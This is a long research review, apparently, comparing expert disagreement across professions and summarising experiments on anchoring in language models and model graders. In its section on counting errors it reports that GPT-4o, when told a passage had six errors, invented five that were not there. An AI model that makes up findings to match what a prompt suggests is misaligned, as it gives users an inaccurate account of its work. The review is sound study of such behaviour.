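Many reviewers complied, and the openers' initial scores, on a scale from 1 to 6, averaged 4.03 in the favourable group and 2.76 in the unfavourable group. Yet the conference accepted 21% of the papers with a favourable opener and 25% of those with an unfavourable one. The difference was not significant, and it was in the opposite direction from what herding would produce. At the upper end of the confidence interval, a favourable opener raises the acceptance rate by 1 percentage point.

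The reviewers' scores put a tighter limit on the effect of who speaks first. The average change after discussion was 0.01 points in both groups, and the interval for the difference extends only to 0.04 points. The openers' opinions differed by 1.27 points, so the choice of opener shifted scores by at most about 3% of that gap. Reviewers did change their minds, but they moved towards the average of the initial scores whoever spoke first.

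A lack of statistical power can't explain that result. The manipulation, however, was weaker than in the experiments with jurists and doctors. Every reviewer had already read the paper and written a review, and could see the other reviews before the discussion began. Changing who opened the discussion therefore changed the speaking order but didn't introduce a new number, whereas jurists who threw dice saw the number before they chose a sentence. The trial shows that a disputed criterion isn't enough to make people follow the first speaker, but reviewers might still be swayed by an anchor they saw before writing their reviews.

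Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Teplitskiy and others (2019) in which 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores from invented colleagues. Such changes can be sensible, because an apparent colleague's opinion is evidence about a paper. A test as strict as the dice experiment on jurists would require showing reviewers a plainly random score before they read the paper.

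## How far experts disagree across tasks

Reviewers who don't follow the first speaker can still disagree widely. If judgments are least stable where the standard is vague, experts in a profession should disagree most on the tasks with the vaguest standards. Comparing tasks within one profession is fairer than comparing teachers with doctors, because training and procedures stay roughly the same across those tasks.

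### The pattern in five professions

Exam markers in England provide the largest body of evidence. Exam boards check markers by slipping in answers that senior examiners have already marked, then comparing each marker's mark with the senior examiners' "definitive" one. *Marking consistency metrics*, by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, analysed 16.4 million marks for Ofqual, the exams regulator, nearly all from these checks, and estimated how often candidates would receive the grade that the definitive marks imply. For a single paper, the average probability was 0.875 in mathematics and 0.51 in English literature. For whole qualifications, where errors on different papers partly cancel, the probability ranged from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature.

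According to HEPI's *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*, about 81 in 100 candidates who take A levels in mathematics, further mathematics and physics get three correct grades, compared with about 20 in 100 who take English language, English literature and history. "Correct" is too strong a word for the essay subjects, since more than one mark may be justified for some answers and the boards record only one. Most of the errors are also small, and in every qualification more than 95% of candidates would get the definitive grade or the one next to it.

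Ofqual's first study already showed a gap between subjects. *Half of English Literature exam papers not given 'correct' grade, Ofqual finds* (Dickens, 2016) reported that nearly half of candidates did not receive the definitive grade on an English literature paper. In a 2025 reply to a parliamentary question, Ofqual still cited its marking consistency research and described marking as generally good.

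Agreement among breast pathologists varies even more between tasks. Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, had 115 American pathologists diagnose 60 biopsies each, from one slide per biopsy. Three leading experts had already diagnosed every slide separately and then agreed on a reference diagnosis. The categories run from benign tissue through atypia (abnormal growth that raises the risk of cancer) and ductal carcinoma in situ, or DCIS (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts), to invasive cancer.

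| Reference diagnosis | Pathologists who agreed | Chose something more serious | Chose something less serious | Experts' own first diagnoses that agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 87% | 13% | – | 91% |
| Atypia | 48% | 17% | 35% | 80% |
| DCIS | 84% | 3% | 13% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | – | 4% | 97% |

The pathologists received no standard definitions, so they had to apply the criteria they used at work. The experts' figures are biased in their favor because they set the reference themselves, but they too disagreed most about atypia.

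Specialists still find atypia hard to judge. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* (2024), 13 British and Irish breast experts judged whether atypia was present in ten cases. Their overall agreement was 64%, with a kappa of only 0.22, partly because the cases were chosen to be difficult.

Fingerprint examiners are also less consistent on comparisons they rate as difficult. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) gave 72 examiners pairs of prints they had judged about seven months earlier, without telling them the pairs were repeats. Examiners who had declared a match declared it again 92% of the time when they had rated the comparison easy or moderate, and 69% of the time when they had rated it difficult. The chance that a different examiner would declare the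 same match was 85% for the easier comparisons and 55% for the difficult ones.

In psychiatry, the best-known figure comes from the field trials of DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, where repeated diagnoses of major depressive disorder had a kappa of 0.28 (*The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders*). Critics of the manual regarded this as much too low. In *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders* (2020), trained interviewers used the same computer-assisted script to interview 60 people twice, about nine days apart. Kappa was 0.90 for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 0.30 for social anxiety disorder. Hoyer, Voss and colleagues (2020) published a correction reporting multiple errors in the paper's results, so those two numbers are only a rough guide. People's symptoms and what they choose to mention also change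 between interviews, so a second interview is not quite the same case.

The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, have twice sent about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits the 2014 experiment, in which the committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers in 2021, or 23%. Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on 35%. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

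The 2021 committees agreed even less on vaguer questions. One picked 29 papers for special presentations and the other picked 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. The committees disagreed 8% less than random choices would, compared with 35% less for acceptance. They also flagged 23 and 22 papers for an ethics review, with 3 in common. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute this to reviewers' uncertainty about what to flag.

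ICLR, another large machine learning conference, publishes its reviews. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used nine years of ICLR scores to estimate that two committees would disagree on 20–25% of papers, with no clear trend since 2017. The method somewhat underestimated disagreement when tested against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment.

In all of these professions, experts agree less on the tasks that seem less well defined. But atypia differs from invasive cancer, and English literature from mathematics, in more than how clear the standard is, and two of the other differences can lower agreement by themselves.

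### How much the cases differ

Experts agree more easily about how to rank cases when the cases are very different from each other. When markers' errors are unrelated to the true scores, the reliability of a mark is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between candidates:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{SD_{\text{true}}^2}{SD_{\text{true}}^2 + SD_{\text{error}}^2}$$

Suppose markers' errors have a standard deviation of 5 marks. In a mixed group whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20, reliability is 400/425, or 0.94. In a selective school where true scores have a standard deviation of only 5, it is 25/50, or 0.50. Markers use the same mark scheme and differ by as many marks in both groups, but reliability is lower in the selective school because the candidates' true scores are closer together.

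At ICLR, reviews of the same paper became less correlated between 2023 and 2025, even though reviewers disagreed slightly less. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) compares reviewers' first scores from those years, when the rating scale and review form did not change. The variance among scores for the same paper fell from 2.27 to 2.05, while the variance between papers fell from 0.73 to 0.49. By the formula above, the correlation between two reviews of a paper therefore fell from 0.24 (0.73/3.00) to 0.19 (0.49/2.54). If the variance between papers had stayed at 0.73, the correlation would have risen to 0.26. Someone who saw only the correlations might have blamed careless reviewers or a vaguer idea of merit.

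Arbuzov and colleagues can't tell why the papers' scores moved closer together. Conferences may be receiving more middling work, or reviewers may have become reluctant to give top scores. The share of low scores hardly changed, which is weak evidence that reviewers haven't become harsher in general.

Kappa also depends on the mix of cases, since it falls when one answer is rare. In *Towards a New Standard* (2025), two pathologists judged 146 images of breast tissue. Their kappa was 0.94 for whether a tumour was present but only 0.65 for whether the specimen was suitable for assessment, although they agreed on more than 97% of cases for both questions. Rarity could also explain some of the gap between PTSD and social anxiety disorder.

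Differences in spread can't explain the results for atypia in the same way. Elmore and colleagues report simple percentages for each reference diagnosis, and these don't fall just because the whole set of biopsies is less varied. The percentages depend more on how many biopsies lie near the boundary of their category.

### Cases near a boundary

Experts often have to turn a continuous impression into a category, and small errors then matter most near the cut-off. Suppose that everyone accepts the same sharp cut-off, and that each reading of a case equals its true value plus an error with a standard deviation of 1. If the case lies 0.2 above the cut-off, a reading falls on the correct side 58% of the time. Two independent readings therefore disagree with probability 2 × 0.58 × 0.42, or about 49%, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses. If the case lies 2 above the cut-off, a reading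 is correct 97.7% of the time and two readings disagree only about 4% of the time.

Lung cancer pathologists disagree even when the criterion is very clear. They estimate what percentage of tumour cells carry a protein called PD-L1, with cut-offs at 1% and 50%. In *Development and validation of a supervised deep learning algorithm*, three pathologists scored 199 cases. Any two of them put a case in the same category only 75% of the time, and their estimates differed by 8 percentage points on average. They agreed on what 50% means but could not count the cells precisely by eye. In this report's terms, the percentage is an unknown fact rather than a disputed criterion.

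Interviews about PTSD show how agreement can fall when a score is turned into a category. In *Psychometric properties of the German version of the clinician-administered PTSD scale* (2025), 87 people had the same interview twice. Agreement between their two total scores was 0.92, where 1 is perfect, but kappa for the yes-or-no diagnosis was only 0.70 because 11 people changed category. If the scores follow a bell curve and the diagnosis splits it in the middle, we would expect a kappa of (2/π) × arcsin(0.92), or 0.74. The actual diagnostic rules are more complicated than one cut-off, but turning the score into a category accounts for most of the drop, without any disagreement about what PTSD is.

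The exam figures depend on boundaries too. Rhead and colleagues point out that a candidate's chance of the definitive grade dips near each grade boundary, and that the overall figure is lower when grades are only a few marks wide. We can estimate the size of the effect by assuming that candidates are spread evenly across a grade and that marking errors follow a bell curve:

| Width of the grade, as a multiple of the SD of marking error | Chance of the definitive grade |
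|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.80 |
| 6.4 | 0.88 |

Markers with the same error would look much better in a subject with wider grades. English literature's 0.51 corresponds to a grade width of 1.5, and mathematics' 0.875 to a width of 6.4. If marking were equally accurate in both subjects, mathematics grades would have to be more than four times as wide. The design of the papers seems unlikely to produce so large a difference, so English literature is probably harder to mark consistently.

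Even then, a disputed criterion is only one possible reason. Mathematics papers mostly contain short questions worth a few marks each, while literature papers contain long essays. Errors on many short questions partly cancel, and a long essay gives a tired marker more chances to miss something. To isolate the effect of the criterion, we would need questions of the same length and value that differ in how much the mark scheme leaves to the marker's judgment. Rhead and colleagues compare six-mark questions in seven subjects, and geography had some of the lowest rates of exact agreement. But six-mark questions in physics and history require very different kinds of answer.

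The same calculation could explain the 48% agreement on atypia. Atypia lies between benign tissue and DCIS, so a pathologist can err in either direction. If the category were only 1.4 times as wide as the typical reading error, agreement would be 48% even if every pathologist drew its edges in the same places. But lying between two categories isn't enough to cause low agreement, because DCIS does too, and pathologists agreed with the reference on 84% of DCIS cases. The atypia cases would also have to lie closer to the edges, which is plausible because Elmore and colleagues describe tissue as varying continuously from benign to malignant.

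On the atypia slides, pathologists chose a less serious diagnosis twice as often as a more serious one, which a narrow category doesn't obviously explain. Ordinary pathologists may require stronger evidence of atypia than the experts did, which would be a real difference in criteria. Or more of the slides may have been close to benign than close to DCIS. To tell, we would need a measure of how abnormal each slide was.

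Close calls also account for some of the disagreement at NeurIPS. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed senior members of the 2021 committees the other committee's reviews and asked what they thought of the disagreement. In 48% of responses, they described the paper as borderline and saw no real disagreement. Excluding disagreements over papers that one of the committees had marked as movable lowered the disagreement rate from 23% to 16%. But in 45% of responses, members stood by their own committee's decision, and the two committees reached unanimous but opposite verdicts on 24 papers. The survey covered fewer than half of the disputed papers, so its percentages are approximate.

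### Evidence of a disputed criterion

Asking the same expert to judge a case twice can help separate these explanations. If experts disagree because each has a settled but different idea of atypia, they should agree with themselves much more than with each other. If they disagree because the cases are close calls, they should contradict themselves nearly as often as they contradict each other.

Fingerprint examiners contradict themselves fairly often. When the prints came from different fingers, examiners disagreed with their own earlier decisions about 70% as often as they disagreed with each other, so lasting differences between examiners explain at most a small part of the disagreement on those pairs. When examiners changed their decisions, it was almost always on prints that other examiners also disagreed about. Ulery and colleagues conclude that much of the variation comes from forcing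 borderline cases into categories.

*Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites similar evidence from research in which pathologists re-read breast biopsies they had diagnosed months earlier. They repeated their diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of DCIS and 53% of atypia. Their agreement with the experts' reference was very similar, at 96%, 84% and 48%. Most of the disagreement about atypia therefore seems to come from individual pathologists being inconsistent, rather than from groups of pathologists using different fixed definitions.

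A vague criterion could also make a pathologist's repeat readings of the same slide differ. A pathologist with no settled rule for atypia might apply a strict standard in March and a lenient one in September. Repeat readings can rule out lasting disagreement about a definition, but we can't tell from them whether the pathologist saw the slide differently or applied a different standard to it.

Fingerprint comparison comes closest to separating questions that have a defined answer from those that don't, because examiners face both. The researchers knew whether each pair of prints came from the same finger, but there is no agreed rule for how much detail an examiner needs to reach a conclusion. When examiners re-examined randomly chosen pairs that they had not got wrong the first time, they changed 168 of 1,437 decisions. In 159 of these changes, one of the two decisions was that no conclusion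 was possible. The other 9 went from a match to an exclusion.

This is good evidence that examiners are inconsistent about whether there is enough detail, as the hypothesis would predict for a disputed criterion. But "no conclusion" also lies between a match and an exclusion, so a small change in how an examiner reads a smudge would move the verdict there first, even if everyone agreed on how much detail is enough. The sample also left out pairs that examiners had first judged wrongly, and complete reversals were more common among those. Of 226 matching pairs they had wrongly excluded, examiners changed 47 to a match. If examiners recorded the features they saw each time, we could check whether they reached different verdicts from the same features, which would point to an unstable standard rather than unstable perception.

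Discussion is another possible test, because experts who have only overlooked something should agree once a colleague points it out. After two meetings, the British and Irish breast experts became unanimous on two of the eight cases that had divided them and remained split on the other six. In one of those six, 10 of 13 experts had originally seen atypia, but only 3 of 9 did afterwards. The persistent disagreement suggests that the experts were not just missing visible features. However, the attendance changed, and even experts with the same standard may split on a borderline case.

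More agreement after discussion doesn't prove that people share a standard either. In 2025, the correlation between two reviews of an ICLR paper rose from 0.15 before the authors' replies and discussion to 0.33 afterwards. At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between two committees' average scores of the same papers was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it. Reviewers seem to have moved closer to others on their own committee, but not to the other committee. When Arbuzov and colleagues simulated typical score changes without adding new information about the papers, agreement rose but the choice of papers got worse.

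Cortes and Lawrence split the variance of the 2014 NeurIPS review scores into three parts. Quality that all reviewers recognised contributed 1.28, each reviewer's general tendency to score high or low contributed 0.24, and how a particular reviewer saw a particular paper contributed 1.27. Differences in how reviewers use the scale therefore explain only about 9% of the variation, far less than one might expect from the erratic dollar awards in the punitive damages experiment. A likely reason is that the NeurIPS scale describes every point in words. A 7, for instance, means a good paper that the reviewer would accept.

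The 1.27 figure is harder to interpret. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that reviewers may give different weight to originality, rigour and clarity, which would be a clear case of a disputed criterion. But no reviewer scored the same paper twice, so their model can't separate lasting differences in taste from temporary variation in a reviewer's scoring.

Their model may also overstate how much reviewers agree on a paper's quality. If each committee has three independent reviewers, the committees' average scores should correlate at 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/3), or 0.75, but the actual correlation was 0.55. Discussion within each committee could explain the gap, because the model would count a view the reviewers reached together as part of the paper's quality. Huang raises the same problem with ICLR scores.

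### Disagreement without anchors

None of these studies varied an irrelevant number, so they measure noise, not susceptibility to anchors. Noisy judges may still be hard to sway. For example, the NeurIPS experiments suggest that reviewers in this field disagree about many papers, but in the ICML 2020 trial, who opened the discussion barely affected reviewers' scores.

In the precision-weighted model, how far an anchor moves a judge depends on how unsure the judge feels, which can differ from how much their judgments vary. About 93% of the pathologists in Elmore and colleagues' study said they were confident in their assessments of breast cases. If they felt as confident about each atypia slide, the model predicts that an anchor would hardly move them, even though they missed the reference diagnosis about half the time. But they were describing breast cases in general, and may well have felt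 less sure about the slides they disagreed on.

Studies of noise provide a baseline for experiments that manipulate context. When Ulery and colleagues showed fingerprint examiners the same prints again, the examiners changed about one in ten of their matches and exclusions. At that rate, we would expect about 2.4 changes in 24 decisions. Dror and Charlton's examiners made four after receiving misleading information, only one or two more than ordinary inconsistency would produce.

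## Experiments on anchoring in language models

People can't unsee an anchor, so most experiments on them compare different groups. A language model starts each conversation afresh, so researchers can ask the same model the same question with a low number in the prompt, with a high number and with none, and measure how far its answer moves. They can also measure the model's confidence before any anchor appears, which few experiments on people do.

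### Answers and probabilities

One way to measure anchoring in a model is to copy the human experiments. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) used a model to help write SynAnchors, a set of 100 questions that other models were unlikely to know the answers to. In 60 of them, the model first says whether the answer is above or below an anchor and then gives an estimate. One of these questions is how much water avocado growers use in a year. The answer is about 6.9 billion cubic metres, and the anchors are 3.65 and 10.85 billion. Models' answers often vary between attempts, so Huang and colleagues asked each question 100 times per anchor and calculated the anchoring index from the medians. The other 40 questions come after an unrelated number, such as the number of socks in a drawer.

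Alternatively, a researcher with access to the model's probabilities can score each candidate answer directly, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. This can reveal shifts too small to change which answer is most probable.

*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) scored every whole percentage from 0 to 100 as an answer to questions such as what share of UN members are Asian countries. The prompt mentioned a spinner or wheel that had stopped at 10 or 65, as in the original wheel-of-fortune experiment. Across six models, changing the number from 10 to 65 raised the average estimate by a median of about 7 percentage points, an anchoring index of 0.13. The index for people was 0.36, but they answered a different question. The models were also small and dated, ranging from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B.

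### Confidence without correctness

Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, tested whether anchors affect a model less when it is more certain. They took 50 factual questions from a public collection of human anchoring experiments and began each prompt with a sentence about a slot machine stopping on a number. Each question had nine fixed candidate answers. For Gandhi's age at death, which was 78, the candidates ran from 64 to 79 and the slot machine stopped on either 64 or 79.

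Their measure of confidence was the probability of the model's favourite answer when there was no anchor. They also recorded how far the model's average estimate was from the truth without an anchor, as a proportion of the true value. To measure the effect of an anchor, they added up the changes in the probabilities of the nine answers and halved the total:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{9}\left|P_{\text{no anchor}}(i) - P_{\text{anchor}}(i)\right|$$

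The shift is the share of probability that moves from some answers to others. If an anchor lowers the probability of the answer 78 from 0.40 to 0.30, raises that of 79 from 0.20 to 0.30 and changes nothing else, the shift is 0.10.

Owusu and Feldman tested three versions each of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 7 billion. The base version was trained only to continue text, and the instruction-tuned version was trained further to follow instructions. The distilled version was trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model that reasons at length before it answers.

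Anchors shifted the models' answers less when the models were more confident. An increase of one standard deviation in confidence was associated with a shift that was 0.037 smaller, or 0.052 smaller in an analysis that allowed for differences between models and between questions. Once the analysis included confidence, the size of a model's error did not detectably predict the shift, so confident models shifted about as little when they were wrong as when they were right. The main results held when Owusu and Feldman expanded the set to 99 questions.

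The hypothesis tends to conflate whether a question has a definite answer with how firmly a model holds its own answer. Every question Owusu and Feldman asked had a definite answer, so the existence of a ground truth can't explain why the models moved more on some questions than on others. How close the models were to the truth didn't explain it either. The precision-weighted model predicts this pattern. Owusu and Feldman tested only facts, but if the same holds for disputed criteria, a language model with a firm but arbitrary idea of what counts as toxic should be hard to move.

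Part of the pattern follows from how probabilities work. Suppose an anchor always divides the odds of the model's favourite answer by 2.7. An answer with a probability of 50% falls to 27%, but one with a probability of 95% falls only to about 88%. The same change in odds therefore shifts a confident answer's probability less, even if the model has no special resistance to anchors when it is confident.

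The effect of post-training, the further training that turns a base model into the other two versions, is less certain. In the pooled base models, confidence hardly predicted the shift. An extra standard deviation of confidence was associated with a shift about 0.08 smaller in the instruction-tuned models and 0.07 smaller in the distilled ones. Owusu and Feldman suggest that the two base models may express confidence on different scales, and support this with a separate regression for each model. But those regressions include a term for every question, and each model has only one confidence score per question. The question terms should absorb anything that confidence could explain, so the regressions can't test this explanation.

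Some of the shifts weren't anchoring. Across all the models, 82.5% of the shifts were towards the anchor, but the instruction-tuned Qwen model moved towards low anchors on only half of the questions, as often as chance would predict. The anchors in the Gandhi example are also among the candidate answers, so a model that tends to repeat numbers it has just read would look anchored. Nobody changed the models' confidence experimentally. Training a model to be sure of a false answer and then showing it an anchor would be a stronger test. All six models are small and open-weight, and larger models may behave differently.

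### Where the anchor acts

In a related experiment, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) examined the internals of four of these models in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*. They turned 100 factual questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options, and compared prompts containing a slot-machine number with prompts in which a string of Xs replaced it. All four models moved towards both the low and the high anchor. Because the options cover the range between the anchors, adding the two movements gives a rough anchoring index of 0.34 for the instruction-tuned Qwen model, 0.25 for its base version and less than 0.1 for both Llama models.

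Owusu and colleagues then ranked the connections between the models' components by how much they affected the models' choice between the correct option and the anchor. To check the ranking, they kept the top connections at the values they had with the Xs and set the rest to the values they had with the anchor. A small share of the connections was enough to undo most of the anchor's effect.

High and low anchors worked through much the same connections. This would fit an explanation in which the models mostly carry the number itself forward to the answer. It does not rule out selective accessibility, in which high and low anchors bring different facts to mind, because the same connections could carry different facts. Instruction tuning changed which connections mattered most, but they stayed in roughly the same layers.

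### Whether stronger models anchor less

Huang and colleagues found less anchoring in larger models and in reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. They counted a question as anchored if the effect was both statistically significant and large, with an index above 0.4 for related anchors or an average change of more than 20% for unrelated numbers.

| Model | Anchoring index, related anchors | Questions anchored by related anchors | Questions anchored by unrelated numbers |
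|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 48% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 0.32 | 33% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 0.28 | 32% | 15% |

These figures probably exaggerate the difference. Huang and colleagues ignored the sign of the index, so a model that moved away from the anchor also counted as anchored. For unrelated numbers, they averaged the absolute differences between pairs of answers, which are large for any model that answers erratically. Still, *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also reports less anchoring in reasoning models, in simulated price negotiations where the seller was told to use an anchor.

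By contrast, *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024) reports that hints consistently biased stronger GPT models, and that telling the models to reason step by step or ignore the hint didn't fully remove the bias. The two findings are compatible. Lou and Sun looked for significant differences in the direction of the hint, and a model whose answers hardly vary can show a significant difference even if the hint shifts its answers very little. Some of their hints were also expert opinions, which a sensible judge would take into account.

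I suspect much of the apparent improvement comes from knowledge. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on general knowledge and on invented quantities. Its median anchoring index was exactly 0 for general knowledge and between 0.90 and 1.01 for invented quantities. The same model can therefore look immune or completely suggestible, depending on whether it already has an answer. Anchors will affect a model that knows more less often on a fixed set of factual questions, even if it is just as suggestible when it doesn't know the answer.

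Recent models can answer so many factual questions that such questions are becoming a poor test of anchoring. Jhang prepared 50 factual questions, 30 of them from SynAnchors, for *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026). In trials, GPT-6.1 Sol and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash could already answer too many of them, so Jhang dropped the formal anchoring tests for those models. Jhang did run the test on Claude Sonnet 5.5, and it did not confirm that random numbers anchored the model's answers.

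Jhang also tested whether a model anchors less if it has to give five weighted estimates instead of one. The anchors were 1.5 times the true value and the true value divided by 1.5, and the prompt said that they came from a random number generator. Jhang calculated the anchoring index from logarithms, so it measures proportional changes. For Qwen3-8B, asking for five estimates reduced the index from 0.95 to 0.34. Its typical estimate after the high anchor was 2.2 times its estimate after the low anchor when it gave one estimate, and 1.3 times when it gave five. For gpt-oss-120b, the index rose from 0.04 to 0.20, and the gap between its estimates grew from about 3% to 17%. Perhaps asking for several answers makes a model with one firm answer produce alternatives, and it uses the number in the prompt as a ready source for them. Jhang reports these figures as descriptive and didn't test that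 explanation.

Giving models relevant information has also had mixed results, although it reduced anchoring in people in Smith and colleagues' experiment. When Huang and colleagues added background facts, the share of questions on which unrelated numbers anchored Llama-3.1-8B rose from 29% to 62%. Those facts may have acted as anchors themselves. One fact added to a question about plastic waste, for example, was that Britain has 27.8 million households.

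### Counting errors in a text

Telling a model what to find can sway its judgment even when the answer can be checked. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six models to find the language errors in 123 short passages. A human annotator had marked three to seven errors in each. One version of the prompt put the number of errors at exactly two more than the annotator had marked, and another put it at two fewer.

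| Models | Change in reported errors when the stated number rose by 4 | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.3 to 3.7 | 0.82 to 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.04 to 0.05 |

GPT-4o found one of the four errors in one passage when the prompt gave no number. When told there were six, it reported the same error and invented five more. The Gemini models' answers barely changed with the number, but they reported two or three errors too few on average regardless of the prompt, so they weren't necessarily better at the task.

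The prompt stated the number as a fact, so the models may have been following what looked like an instruction. Yang accepts that the experiment can't separate this from anchoring. The experiment still shows that a model can have the whole text and fail to check a number against it. Careful editors can also disagree about what counts as an error, so the task isn't perfectly defined. Without a stated number, GPT-5.4 reported about seven more errors per passage than the annotator, and some of that gap may reflect a stricter standard.

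### Facts, forecasts and valuations

A direct test of the hypothesis would ask a model about facts, forecasts and valuations with equivalent anchors, but no published experiment appears to do this. SynAnchors includes questions of fact and questions about what the model would pay for things such as a cinema ticket, but Huang and colleagues don't report the two kinds separately. Researchers could use Owusu and Feldman's measure of confidence to pick prices and facts about which a model is equally sure.

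The contrast in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* doesn't cleanly test whether instability concentrates where the ground truth is poorly defined, because an invented quantity lacks a true value and is also something the model knows nothing about. The anchor may be the only relevant number available, so adopting it could be reasonable. The paper notes that a fairer test would use questions on which the model has different degrees of partial knowledge.

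*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison between tasks. Eight models graded 20 texts on a scale from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included a previous score, which the researchers had chosen at random from those below the pass mark of 4. This lowered the average grade by 0.05 points for code reviews, 0.28 for creative writing, 0.32 for summaries and 0.34 for answers to factual questions.

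Grades for creative writing didn't shift more than grades for factual answers, as they should have if vague criteria made graders easier to influence. But there were only five texts of each kind, and grading a factual answer out of 5 still requires judgment about quality. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average grade fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 whether the previous score was 1.0 or 3.9. The model may have been responding to the information that an earlier grader had failed the text more than to the score itself.

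## How stable model graders are across tasks

In Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment, showing model graders a random earlier score shifted their own scores about as much on factual answers as on creative writing. Developers seldom show a grader a random score, but other irrelevant features often vary, such as the order of the answers, the wording of the instructions and the grading model. If the hypothesis is right, these should matter most on tasks with vague criteria.

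Model graders get their grading instructions in a prompt. Some score one answer at a time, perhaps from 1 to 10. Others compare two answers and pick the better one or call a tie. Comparing answers avoids the problem of a scale with no fixed standard for what separates a 7 from an 8. But comparing every pair among ten answers takes 45 comparisons, while scoring them takes only ten gradings, and one answer in each pair has to come first.

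### Layers of instability

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) distinguishes four layers of instability. A grader can change its verdict between identical runs, because language models choose their words partly by chance. It can favour the answer in a particular position. Its verdict can depend on the wording of the prompt or on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the word choice is. Finally, a different model may reach a different verdict.

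Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared a pair of answers to each of 29 questions, repeating each comparison 50 times. The flip rate is the share of runs that differ from the grader's most frequent verdict. A grader that picks answer A 43 times and answer B 7 times has a flip rate of 14%. Two runs of that grader would disagree with a probability of 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or 24%.

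| What changed | Result |
|---|---|
| The run, at the default temperature | Average flip rates of 13.3% and 13.9% |
| The run, at temperature 0 | Average flip rates of 2.8% and 7.9% |
| The wording of the prompt | The usual verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases |
| The grader | The two models' usual verdicts differed on 7 of 29 questions |

These figures describe close calls, because Yagubyan deliberately paired good answers. The answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 when the graders scored them separately. Even so, flip rates varied widely between questions. Each grader had a flip rate of 6% or less on at least half of the questions and more than 20% on eight of them.

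The results on order are harder to interpret. On 72% of the questions, GPT-4o-mini usually chose answer A, which Yagubyan describes as the one shown first. But GPT-4o-mini wrote every answer A and GPT-4o wrote every answer B, and Yagubyan also describes shuffling the order between runs. The 72% may therefore reflect which model wrote the answer, and the shuffling may have caused some of the apparently random flips.

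Repeating a comparison and taking the majority verdict reduces only random variation. A single run matched the majority of 50 runs 87% of the time, and a majority of 11 runs matched the 50-run majority 95% of the time. But if a grader always favours the first answer or judges quality by an odd standard, the majority verdict will have the same bias.

### Sentiment and toxicity

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) has the best comparison of a sharper criterion with a vaguer one. In the study, people rated 501 sentences for sentiment, from very negative to very positive, and 521 for toxicity, from harmless to hate speech. Both scales ran from 1 to 7 and described every point in words. People agreed less about toxicity (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68) than about sentiment (0.86).

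Vaugrante and Hagendorff then had ten recent models rate the same sentences. They combined each model with three prompts, from a bare instruction to a long guide with examples, and with four response scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100). That gave 120 designs for each task. They converted all the scores to the 1-to-7 scale and compared them with the average human ratings.

The graders missed the human average by 0.37 points per sentence for sentiment and by 0.61 for toxicity. The typical error exceeded 0.5 points in 3% of the sentiment designs and 83% of the toxicity designs, a much starker contrast only because the 0.5 threshold lies between the two averages. Random error in the human ratings explains little of the difference between the tasks. Ten people rated each sentiment sentence and fifteen rated each toxicity sentence, so by the standard formula for averages, both sets of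 mean ratings should have a reliability of about 0.97 or higher.

A grader's distance from human opinion is a matter of validity. To measure instability, Vaugrante and Hagendorff changed one feature of the design at a time and recorded how far the grader's average score moved:

| Feature changed | Sentiment | Toxicity | Toxicity without the −3 to 3 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response scale | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
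| Detail in the prompt | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Model | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

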